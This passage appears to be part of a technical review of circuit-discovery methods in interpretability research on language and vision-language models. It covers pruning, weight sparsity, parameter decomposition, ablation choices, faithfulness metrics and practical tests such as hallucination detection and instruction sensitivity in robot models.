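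| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | Hidden neurons kept (of 36,864) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 34 | 6 | About 9,700 | 95.8% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name | 32 | 3 | About 3,300 | 98.4% |
| Giving a war an end date after its start date | 9 | 6 | About 3,400 | 99.2% |

The edge-based methods that Haider and colleagues tested for comparison kept nearly all the MLP blocks and neurons, which suggests that edge circuits between whole blocks contain a lot of irrelevant computation. On the name and pronoun tasks, however, the best edge-based circuit matched the model's full set of predictions more closely than the smaller circuits did, although accuracy was about the same.

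Haider and colleagues also masked the coordinates of each MLP block's output. They could remove a smaller share of these coordinates than of the hidden neurons on all three tasks, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that output coordinates make poor units.

One search with this method took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of GPU memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB for a method that trains masks on edges. Haider and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU, so running it on a VLM of similar size might be feasible, although image tokens would add to the memory needed.

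This approach still involves some choice of unit, because Haider and colleagues set separate penalties for the different levels, and these determine how many neurons count as much as one head. Different penalties could produce a different mixture of units. The result also lists parts without showing which ones exchange information, and several thousand neurons are still too many to explain one by one.

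### Models with sparse weights

If ordinary models don't contain small, readable circuits, researchers can train models that do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with small transformers that predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

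The circuits use very fine units. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues trained masks to find the smallest circuit that kept the error below a set level when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall accuracy at predicting code. Ablating the circuits badly damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

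The clearest example has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A string in a piece of code opens with a single or double quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same kind. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the last position, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Unlike the feature circuits for VLMs, this diagram has no elements that stand for larger groups of components.

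Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on another circuit. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore misjudge the nesting depth in long lists, and it did, even with all its components intact. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score, because it concerns inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

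*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models, and found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model closed a string with the other kind of mark. A similar bridge to a VLM is conceivable, but these results are preliminary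 even for small text-only models.

The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises doubts about the circuits themselves. It reports a replication with new sparse models trained on simple stories. Their circuits were clearly smaller than an ordinary model's on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit achieved over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing what to remove.

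A further test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The author searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, and a circuit can get all of these right by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero. These circuits were small and accurate on the sentences used to find them, but they followed a different rule from the model.

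These experiments replaced activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. The author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. It is also relevant to other methods that train masks, including multi-granular pruning, although that method uses counterfactual activations, which may make such shortcuts harder to find.

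### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights of an existing model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a version developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). Training keeps the number of important subcomponents low, but requires the output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant ones are partly or fully ablated in any combination.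 Since testing every combination is impossible, Bushnaq and colleagues use random combinations and ones optimised to change the output as much as possible.

This is stricter than ablating everything outside the circuit at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, like nodes v2 and v3 in the XOR network, the method treats both as important. In effect, the goal is a circuit that passes a monotonic faithfulness test.

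Researchers decomposed a text-only model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one token. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The stable count is a promising answer to the objection that learned units depend on how many of them researchers ask for, though it doesn't prove that the units are unique.

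The results also cast doubt on attention heads as natural units. Like most language models, this one has a head that mainly attends to the previous token. In the same layer, a single subcomponent of the query matrix drives attention to recent tokens in several heads, and ablating it reduced this attention in all of them. A circuit of heads would list several components for what may be one mechanism.

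Bushnaq and colleagues also had to decide how to count units of different sizes when they compared their method with transcoders. They counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP block, and the total number of parameters in use. When each method was trained with its usual objective, their decomposition gave a better trade-off between size and accuracy by all three measures. The overall advantage disappeared when the training objectives were matched.

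The decomposition loses a good deal of accuracy. With only the important subcomponents active, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training. It withstood about 20 steps of optimisation by the adversary, but not 160.

The size of a circuit can depend heavily on how it is tested. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that produces this answer with the rest ablated, and found six. Four carry the information that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the adversary could switch other subcomponents back on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005.

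Searching with the adversary gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents. Even this circuit wasn't fully robust, as the probability still fell to 0.443 under attack. Explaining a single word took 2,000 optimisation steps, each with several runs of the model. The six subcomponents closely match the strongest pathways in the larger circuit, so they usefully summarise how the model favours "her", but they leave out the parts that stop it from favouring something else. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find small circuits by masking everything else at once, which is how most circuits in VLMs have been tested.

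## How circuits change with the data and the measurement

Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of six subcomponents and another of 150 for the same word in the same sentence, because they tested the two differently. In every search for a minimal circuit, researchers have to choose what replaces the ablated activations, which altered input to compare with, which examples to use, how to score the output and how high the score must be. Most of the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from text-only models. The main exception is the choice of altered input, because images pose a problem that text does not.

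### The replacement value

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies of text-only models and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. Some replaced a component's output everywhere, while others replaced it only along certain paths. The replacement values were averages in some studies and activations from another sentence in others. The studies also differed in whether they treated token positions separately.

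Such details can change a circuit's score even when the circuit stays the same. Wang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87% for their 26-head circuit using averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A post about the retest, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that averaging over only about four sentences reproduces the 87%, and that larger sets give higher scores. The suggested reason is that an average over a few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. The circuit also scored higher on sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

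Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For example, if the outputs of all components outside a banana-counting circuit are set to zero, the circuit itself has to supply the information that the task is counting. Replacing those outputs with their averages over fruit photographs would keep that information.

A stricter replacement doesn't always give a larger circuit, though. A comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that a search can exploit ablation whether the ablated parts are replaced with zeros or averages. In a large network, the search can ablate parts whose effects cancel so that very few remaining parts produce almost any answer. The commenter suggests ablating parts at random strengths instead of completely.

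Researchers can also do the test in reverse, starting with the altered input and restoring activations from the normal run. The two directions can give different results for a single component. If two heads are interchangeable, like A and B in the earlier banana example, ablating one at a time identifies neither, but restoring either one brings back the full score. If both heads are necessary, ablating either one eliminates the answer, but restoring only one has no effect.

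Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Their software for language models therefore reports six kinds of check instead of a single faithfulness score.

### Altering an image

A researcher can often change the right answer to a text prompt by swapping one word, but an object in an image is represented across many tokens. A banana may cover dozens of patches, and the encoder's attention layers spread information about it to other patches, so replacing a few image tokens can leave the model enough information about the banana to answer the question.

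An early solution was to damage every image token at once. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this in BLIP, a VLM in which the question's tokens read the image through separate cross-attention layers. They multiplied the vectors of all 577 image patches by random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. They then restored the normal activation at one position in one layer at a time and measured

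recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted)

where each term is the probability of the right answer. If that probability is 0.8 normally, 0.2 with noise and 0.5 after restoration, recovery is 0.5. Over 200 questions about colour, the states that mattered most were in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the answer decoder.

Noise this strong can take the model far from anything in its training data, since a multiplier of 6 or −4 is only one standard deviation from the mean. Choosing the amount of noise also takes judgement. Palit and colleagues chose a level between one that would make restoration trivial and one that would make it impossible.

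In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanesky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) instead used semantic image pairs, which are two photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They also tried inpainting, in which an image generator redraws part of a photograph.

| Alteration | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Works on any picture | Produces unfamiliar activations, and the noise level is arbitrary |
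| Semantic image pair | Both pictures are natural | Needs labelled photographs, and backgrounds may differ too |
| Inpainting | Keeps most of the original picture | Can add errors, such as extra fingers on a hand |

The choice between image pairs and noise changed which layers looked important. When whole MLP blocks were patched, image pairs pointed to the middle layers of both BLIP and LLaVA, while noise pointed only to the last layer. On BLIP, inpainted pictures gave much the same result as image pairs.

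Golovanesky and colleagues cite, in favour of image pairs, earlier research that also found middle layers important. This is weak support, because nobody knows which layers really matter in these models. The agreement between image pairs and inpainting is more convincing, since the two methods have different flaws.

Different counterfactual images also isolate different components. If the original shows three bananas, a copy with five bananas isolates the components that carry the number, and a copy with three apples isolates those that carry the kind of fruit. A copy with the bananas removed by inpainting, like Żukowska and colleagues' zebra photographs, changes both the number and the kind.

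### Attention heads that recur across tasks

Golovanevsky and colleagues used image pairs to look for important attention heads in BLIP-VQA-Base and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used three datasets to build questions with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" SVO-Probes has photographs labelled with a subject, verb and object. MIT-States shows objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings. The third dataset has small greyscale pictures of faces.

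They altered either the image or the text, never both. To alter the text, they replaced both options with wrong ones of the same length. They restored one head at a time and measured the change in the logit difference. They called a head universal if its effect was consistently two standard deviations above the average across the tasks. BLIP had three such heads:

| Head in BLIP | Altered input | Function |
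|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | Image or text | Object detection: links a word to the matching patches, or an emotion to the mouth |
| Layer 5, head 3 | Image | Object suppression: attends away from the object; on faces, outlier suppression |
| Layer 0, head 11 | Text | Outlier suppression |

Outliers here are uninformative patches that receive extremely high attention on average. A head that suppresses them spreads its attention evenly over the other patches.

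In LLaVA, seven heads mattered whether the researchers altered the image or the text, and all seven suppress outliers. Six are head 24 of layer 16, heads 10 and 30 of layer 18, head 15 of layer 19, head 30 of layer 21 and head 27 of layer 31. The seventh is in layer 28, but the paper lists it as head 2 in one place and head 7 in another. Restoring a head changed the logit difference by an average of up to 0.4 at the "Assistant:" token just before the answer, compared with up to 0.016 at the token for the right option. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that image information flows to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn.

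Golovanesky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads connect words with objects, whereas LLaVA's self-attention heads do not. The claim about LLaVA is too strong, because Kang and colleagues located objects accurately from the attention maps of three heads in the same model. Some of its heads therefore do follow the object, even if they are not among the seven. Golovanesky and colleagues also inferred the heads' functions from attention maps, which are a poor guide to what a head passes on. Their analysis used only questions that BLIP answered correctly, and BLIP gave exactly the expected answer to only 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions.

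### Different samples and different wording

A circuit can also depend on which examples are sampled. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the sample of sentences together with the scoring, ablation and pruning methods, and obtained many different circuits for name completion in GPT-2 small. No method was consistently more stable than the others.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated the effect of a new sample from the effect of new wording. They studied four text-only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on three tasks, including name completion and subject-verb agreement. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from about 10,000, found a circuit of edges for each set and compared the circuits in pairs.

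They trace part of the instability to EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. This treats the activation as if it changed at a constant rate while the input moves from the counterfactual to the original. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second, with gradients of 2.0 and 0:

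EAP-IG score = 1.0 × (2.0 + 0) / 2 = 1.0

CEAP score = (0.9 × 2.0) + (0.1 × 0) = 1.8

If the gradient is constant within each step, the true effect is 1.8. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. The faithfulness result matters because, as Hanna and colleagues argue, overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. Attribution methods also agree only weakly with one another, so a method can be stable and still rank components wrongly.

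Even with better scoring, circuits still changed with the wording of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied by template in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the greater overlap may only mean that each component had more uses. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in unlimited ways.

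### One circuit that mixes several mechanisms

If different examples use different mechanisms, a search that averages over all of them might be expected to fail visibly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that it need not. They mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, addition and questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges:

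| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit has high faithfulness, but it is mostly a combination of the addition and box circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of those circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit implements one mechanism.

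Even within a task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the name-completion sentences, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

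A "minimal" circuit for a task may thus be a union of several smaller circuits, and no single example may need all of it. A VLM, for instance, could use one mechanism to count bananas in a neat row and another to count them in a pile, although neither Wu and colleagues nor Rai and colleagues tested VLMs.

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to score every edge on every example, cluster examples with similar scores and find a separate circuit for each cluster. In all three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. Within tasks, the results were less clear. Of the seven pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other, clustering produced a clear division in four, with different circuits explaining different variants, while random grouping produced a division in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than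 random grouping. Researchers must also choose the number of clusters, so the method is better at suggesting that a task has several mechanisms than at proving it.

### Voting on random subsets

*Certified Circuits* instead tries to find the components that stay in the circuit when the sample changes. For an image class, the procedure is:

1. Delete each photograph from the sample with a probability of 60%, and run any circuit-discovery method on the rest.
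2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if it is reliably in more than 95% of the resulting circuits, and reject it if it is reliably missing from more than 95%. Leave all other components undecided, and therefore outside the final circuit.

The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that its decision about a component would survive a limited number of edits to the sample. An edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph. The guarantee works because a photograph can influence only the runs that keep it, which are 40% of the total. Even if one edit changed the outcome of all those runs, a component with more than 95% of the votes would still have more than 55%. With two edits, 64% of the runs could change, and the majority could disappear. In general,

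number of edits = log(1.5 − vote threshold) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

This gives one edit for the settings above and 59 if each photograph has a 99% chance of deletion. Deleting that many photographs is practical only with a large sample. By this argument, a component keeps its majority after an edit but might not reach 95% again. An edit could also bring an undecided component into the circuit.

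The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. Sizes here are percentages of channels in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and of edges in GPT-2 small:

| Model and test | Size: ordinary → certified | Accuracy: ordinary → certified | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 70.0% → 33.6% | 83% → 95% | 78% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 40.0% → 34.2% | 60% → 94% | 7% |
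| GPT-2 small, name completion | 30.0% → 12.9% | 100% → 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, choosing a later year | 4.0% → 1.0% | 100% → 100% | 100% |

The drop in size is impressive, particularly since the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search. The accuracy on photographs calls for more caution because a bias towards the circuit's own class would raise it, as with Żukowska and colleagues' zebra circuits. The circuit also describes the model's behaviour poorly, since it gets 94% right where the full model gets 7% right.

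In the circuit for digital watches, certification removed neurons that respond to hands and wrists, and accuracy improved. *Certified Circuits* treats such neurons as responding to spurious cues. But if the full model uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation should include those neurons. The method could in principle work on VLMs, but the experiments covered only image classifiers and GPT-2 small.

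### How to score the output

According to the website of *MIB*, the benchmark for language models, researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the part of the model that performs the task well, and the other is to find the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. The watch circuit does better by the first standard than by the second.

The output measure can also hide failures. Suppose a circuit gives "3" a logit of 8, "5" a logit of 4 and "fruit" a logit of 10. The logit difference between "3" and "5" is 4, which looks good, but the circuit answers "fruit". Kullback–Leibler divergence would reveal this because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens. However, Wu and colleagues found that rounding sometimes turned tiny probabilities into zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

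Scores for single examples are especially unreliable. On one sentence, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges whose faithfulness differed from the ideal value of 1 by only 0.267. With more edges, the difference rose to about 80. They explain that such extreme values usually come from dividing by a number close to zero. Suppose the fully ablated model scores 0, and a circuit's score differs from the full model's by 0.2 on each of two prompts:

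| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model strongly prefers the right answer | 4.00 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| Model barely prefers the right answer | 0.02 | 0.22 | 11 |

Averaging the two ratios gives about 6, which exaggerates one of the errors. Adding up the scores before dividing gives 4.02 / 4.02 = 1, which hides both errors because they cancel. Nikankin and colleagues averaged ratios over prompts, so a few prompts on which a VLM was nearly undecided could have affected their circuit sizes. Wu and colleagues recommend being more lenient towards such examples.

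### Scoring every circuit size

A faithfulness threshold is another arbitrary choice. *MIB* avoids it by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then calculates two areas, one for each of the two meanings of faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model difference (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is ideal.

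A shorter curve with four sizes shows how they work:

| Share of edges kept | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The area between two neighbouring sizes is the distance between them multiplied by the average height of the curve. For method A,

CPR = (0.09 × 0.5) + (0.40 × 0.9) + (0.50 × 1.0) = 0.905

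The distances of A's curve from 1 are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, which gives

CMD = (0.09 × 0.5) + (0.40 × 0.1) + (0.50 × 0) = 0.085

Method B wins on CPR (1.16) but loses on CMD (about 0.21), in both cases because its circuits outperform the model. CMD is the more suitable measure for explaining a model.

The example also shows how much the faithfulness threshold can affect circuit size. Method A needs 10% of the edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.8, and 30% to reach 0.9 if faithfulness rises steadily between the measured sizes.

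The areas measure the performance of a discovery method rather than of a particular circuit, and they can be insensitive to how well the method finds circuits small enough for people to read. In the example, circuits with between 1% and 10% of the edges take up only 9% of the horizontal axis, so a method could be much better at finding these small circuits and barely improve its total area.

In *MIB*'s comparison, attribution methods and methods that train masks did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The teams made notable gains by combining several methods and by using regularisation, which makes a search less likely to fit quirks of its sample. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

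The competition also covered only language models, and no successor that includes VLMs appears to exist. A VLM benchmark would need a standard set of altered images for each task, so that its scores can be used to compare methods that are searching for the same circuit.

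## Tests of circuits in practical use

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and size without being any help to the people who have to work with the model. Researchers mean at least three things when they call an explanation useful, and each needs its own test:

| Meaning of "useful" | A direct test |
|---|---|
| A person can understand it | People who study the circuit answer questions about the model better than people who don't |
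| It predicts behaviour on new inputs | Researchers use the circuit to forecast errors, then check whether the model makes them |
| It lets someone change or monitor the model | An intervention or detector that uses the circuit works better than simpler methods |

In VLMs, researchers have mostly tested whether they can change the model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues raised accuracy by back-patching. Comparing circuits led them to the image tokens, but back-patching itself doesn't use the heads and neurons in those circuits. Yang and colleagues steered features to change an answer about Mars, and Żukowska and colleagues used edge circuits to protect CLIP, an image encoder, against misleading text.

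There is less evidence on whether circuits help predict model behaviour. In the clearest success, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted text-only models' errors with nested brackets. Yang and colleagues published labelled diagrams of their VLM circuits but did not test whether the diagrams improved readers' understanding.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible. They want explanations that suit a particular audience and methods that beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. For example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, so a list of interacting layers would not help. Few papers meet this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by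 at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

### Finding the image regions behind a word

In May 2026, Damianos and colleagues tested whether transcoders are better than SAEs at finding the parts of a picture that lead a VLM to write a particular word. They trained both kinds of dictionary on every layer of Gemma-3-4B, using 200 million tokens of text followed by 300 million tokens of mixed image and text data. Each dictionary had 40,960 features, with 64 active at a time, and reconstructed the output of an MLP block. Both kinds were nearly the same in accuracy, with the SAEs leaving 4.8% of the variance unexplained and the transcoders 4.9%.

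For each noun or adjective in a caption, they scored every image patch by adding up the contributions of its active features in all layers:

contribution = (feature's activation) × (change in the word's logit per unit of the feature's direction)

Suppose a patch has two active features. The first has an activation of 3.0 and raises the logit of "dog" by 0.2 per unit. The second has an activation of 1.0 and lowers the logit by 0.1 per unit. The patch's score is (3.0 × 0.2) − (1.0 × 0.1) = 0.5.

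Damianos and colleagues then removed the top 1, 5 or 10 patches and measured how far the word's probability fell and how much less certain the model became. In their examples, the patches transcoders ranked highest matched the word better, and removing them had a larger effect. However, they present these results as individual pictures, with no average over a test set, so it is hard to know how often transcoders do better or by how much.

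It is also unclear why the two maps should differ much. Apart from a constant, a dictionary's active features add up to its reconstruction of the MLP output, and both dictionaries reconstruct that output almost equally well. If a patch's score is a plain sum, the two scores can differ only because of the constants and the reconstruction errors. The baseline the experiment most needed was the real MLP output multiplied by the gradient, which would give a similar map without a dictionary.

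As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches barely changed the answer's probability. This is limited support, since removing any patches should have little effect when the model doesn't need the picture. The circuits are more informative, because they had very few connections between the image tokens and the answer, whereas circuits for words in captions had clear paths from particular image regions. The control used only transcoders, so it doesn't show whether SAEs would have done worse.

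In the same study, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to exactly one token across 10,000 captioned photographs, and about half responded to between 21 and 100 different tokens. Requiring a feature to respond to only one token is a harsh test of clear meaning, because a good "dog" feature should also respond to "dogs" and "puppy". But 45 features responded to all 2,413 tokens, and a reader would learn little from finding one of those in a circuit.

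### Detecting hallucinations from the shape of a circuit

Damianos and colleagues also tried to use circuits to detect hallucinations, which are answers that the picture does not support. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucinations. GPT-5 helped to label 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each answer, they traced a circuit and calculated five properties of its paths:

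| Property | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes on a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Average number of layers a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Average distance between the ends of a path, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of the feature activations (higher means more evenly spread) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Strongest feature's share of the total activation | 5.0% | 5.3% |

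The last three differences were statistically significant, but all five are small. A simple classifier using the five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Guessing should give 0.50, although the random baseline scored 0.55 on this small sample. The sampling error of the AUC is about 0.04, so the signal is probably real.

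The signal is too weak for a practical monitor. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on correct answers, was 0.60. It could reach that score by flagging 60 of the 100 hallucinations and 20 of the 50 correct answers. Three-quarters of the flagged answers would then be hallucinations, compared with two-thirds if it flagged everything.

The only baselines were random guessing and always predicting a hallucination. Damianos and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim to compete with detectors that use the model's output. A fair test would include the probability that the model gave its own answer, which is very easy to record, and a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. It should also include the length of the answer, because the words in a long answer are further from the image, so the difference in token distance could mean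 that correct answers were longer.

A better score would still be a success at monitoring the model rather than understanding it, because someone can't tell what the model misread just from knowing that an answer's entropy is 3.71.

### Where instructions affect a robot model

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, published in October 2026, Theodor Wulff and Angelo Cangelosi examined two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each combines a VLM with an "action expert", a separate transformer module that converts the VLM's output into movements.

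Wulff and Cangelosi used the layer as their unit of intervention. They intervened on the residual stream of each layer in the action expert immediately after the attention step, because the instruction enters that module through attention. They also remark that feature circuits generally have too many nodes for direct intervention, though they do not give this as their reason for choosing layers. For example, a model with 32 layers and 64 active features in each would have 2,048 features to test at every token, compared with 32 layers.

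Researchers sampled 10,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations of ten tasks and altered the instructions in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms ("apple" with "fruit"), reversed directions ("left" to "right"), named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They measured the model's error as the difference between its predicted movement and the recorded one, then estimated how much each layer contributed to the change in that error.

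Reversing directions had the largest estimated effects in both models, mainly in early layers (layer 1 in π0.5, and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T). Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, it had about the same effect as replacing a noun with a synonym. This is worrying for practical use, because a robot told to fetch an absent object should not carry on as usual.

The large effect of directions is harder to interpret. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly followed the word "right" would score badly if the demonstration went left. The effect may therefore show that the models follow directions, not that directions disrupt their predictions. The study also covered only ten tasks, and the scene alone may often show which one the robot should do. Letting the robot act on the altered instructions would help settle both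 points, but the study used only recorded data.

The study shows which layers are sensitive, but it does not identify a circuit because it did not test whether any set of layers is sufficient. Comparing the models' movements could also reveal the weak response to absent objects, without looking inside the models. The internal analysis adds a starting point for finding the cause.

The study's most useful result for circuit research may be that attribution patching can be inaccurate. Wulff and Cangelosi compared its estimates with exact activation patching on a subset of layers, and found a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates were positive while the true effects were negative. Researchers who rely on attribution scores in a new model should therefore check at least some of them with exact activation patching.

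### Clear features that don't affect the answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) supports Joseph's warning that a feature with a clear meaning may have no influence on the answer. It describes two transcoder features that respond to the word "green" and to contexts about green, and directly promote words for green. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

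The researchers explained the difference by looking at the later features that each one feeds. The effective feature connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The ineffective one connects to features for the six-character hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. As the researchers predicted from these connections, suppressing the second feature changed the model's answer about the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

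To see how general this is, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and converted the position of the right one to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

If the right feature comes second out of five, the normalised rank is 0.25. Random ranking would average 0.50.

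| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts, and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts, and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions did barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers deliberately chose features whose descriptions looked alike. Ten groups are also too few for precise estimates. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and all the prompts were text. Still, the examples show that a feature can be interpretable without being effective. Yang and colleagues labelled VLM features in much the same way, so their labels need the same check.

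The result also gives a practical reason to trace connections instead of only listing features. For choosing one feature to steer or monitor, knowing what it feeds into seems to help more than another description of what activates it.

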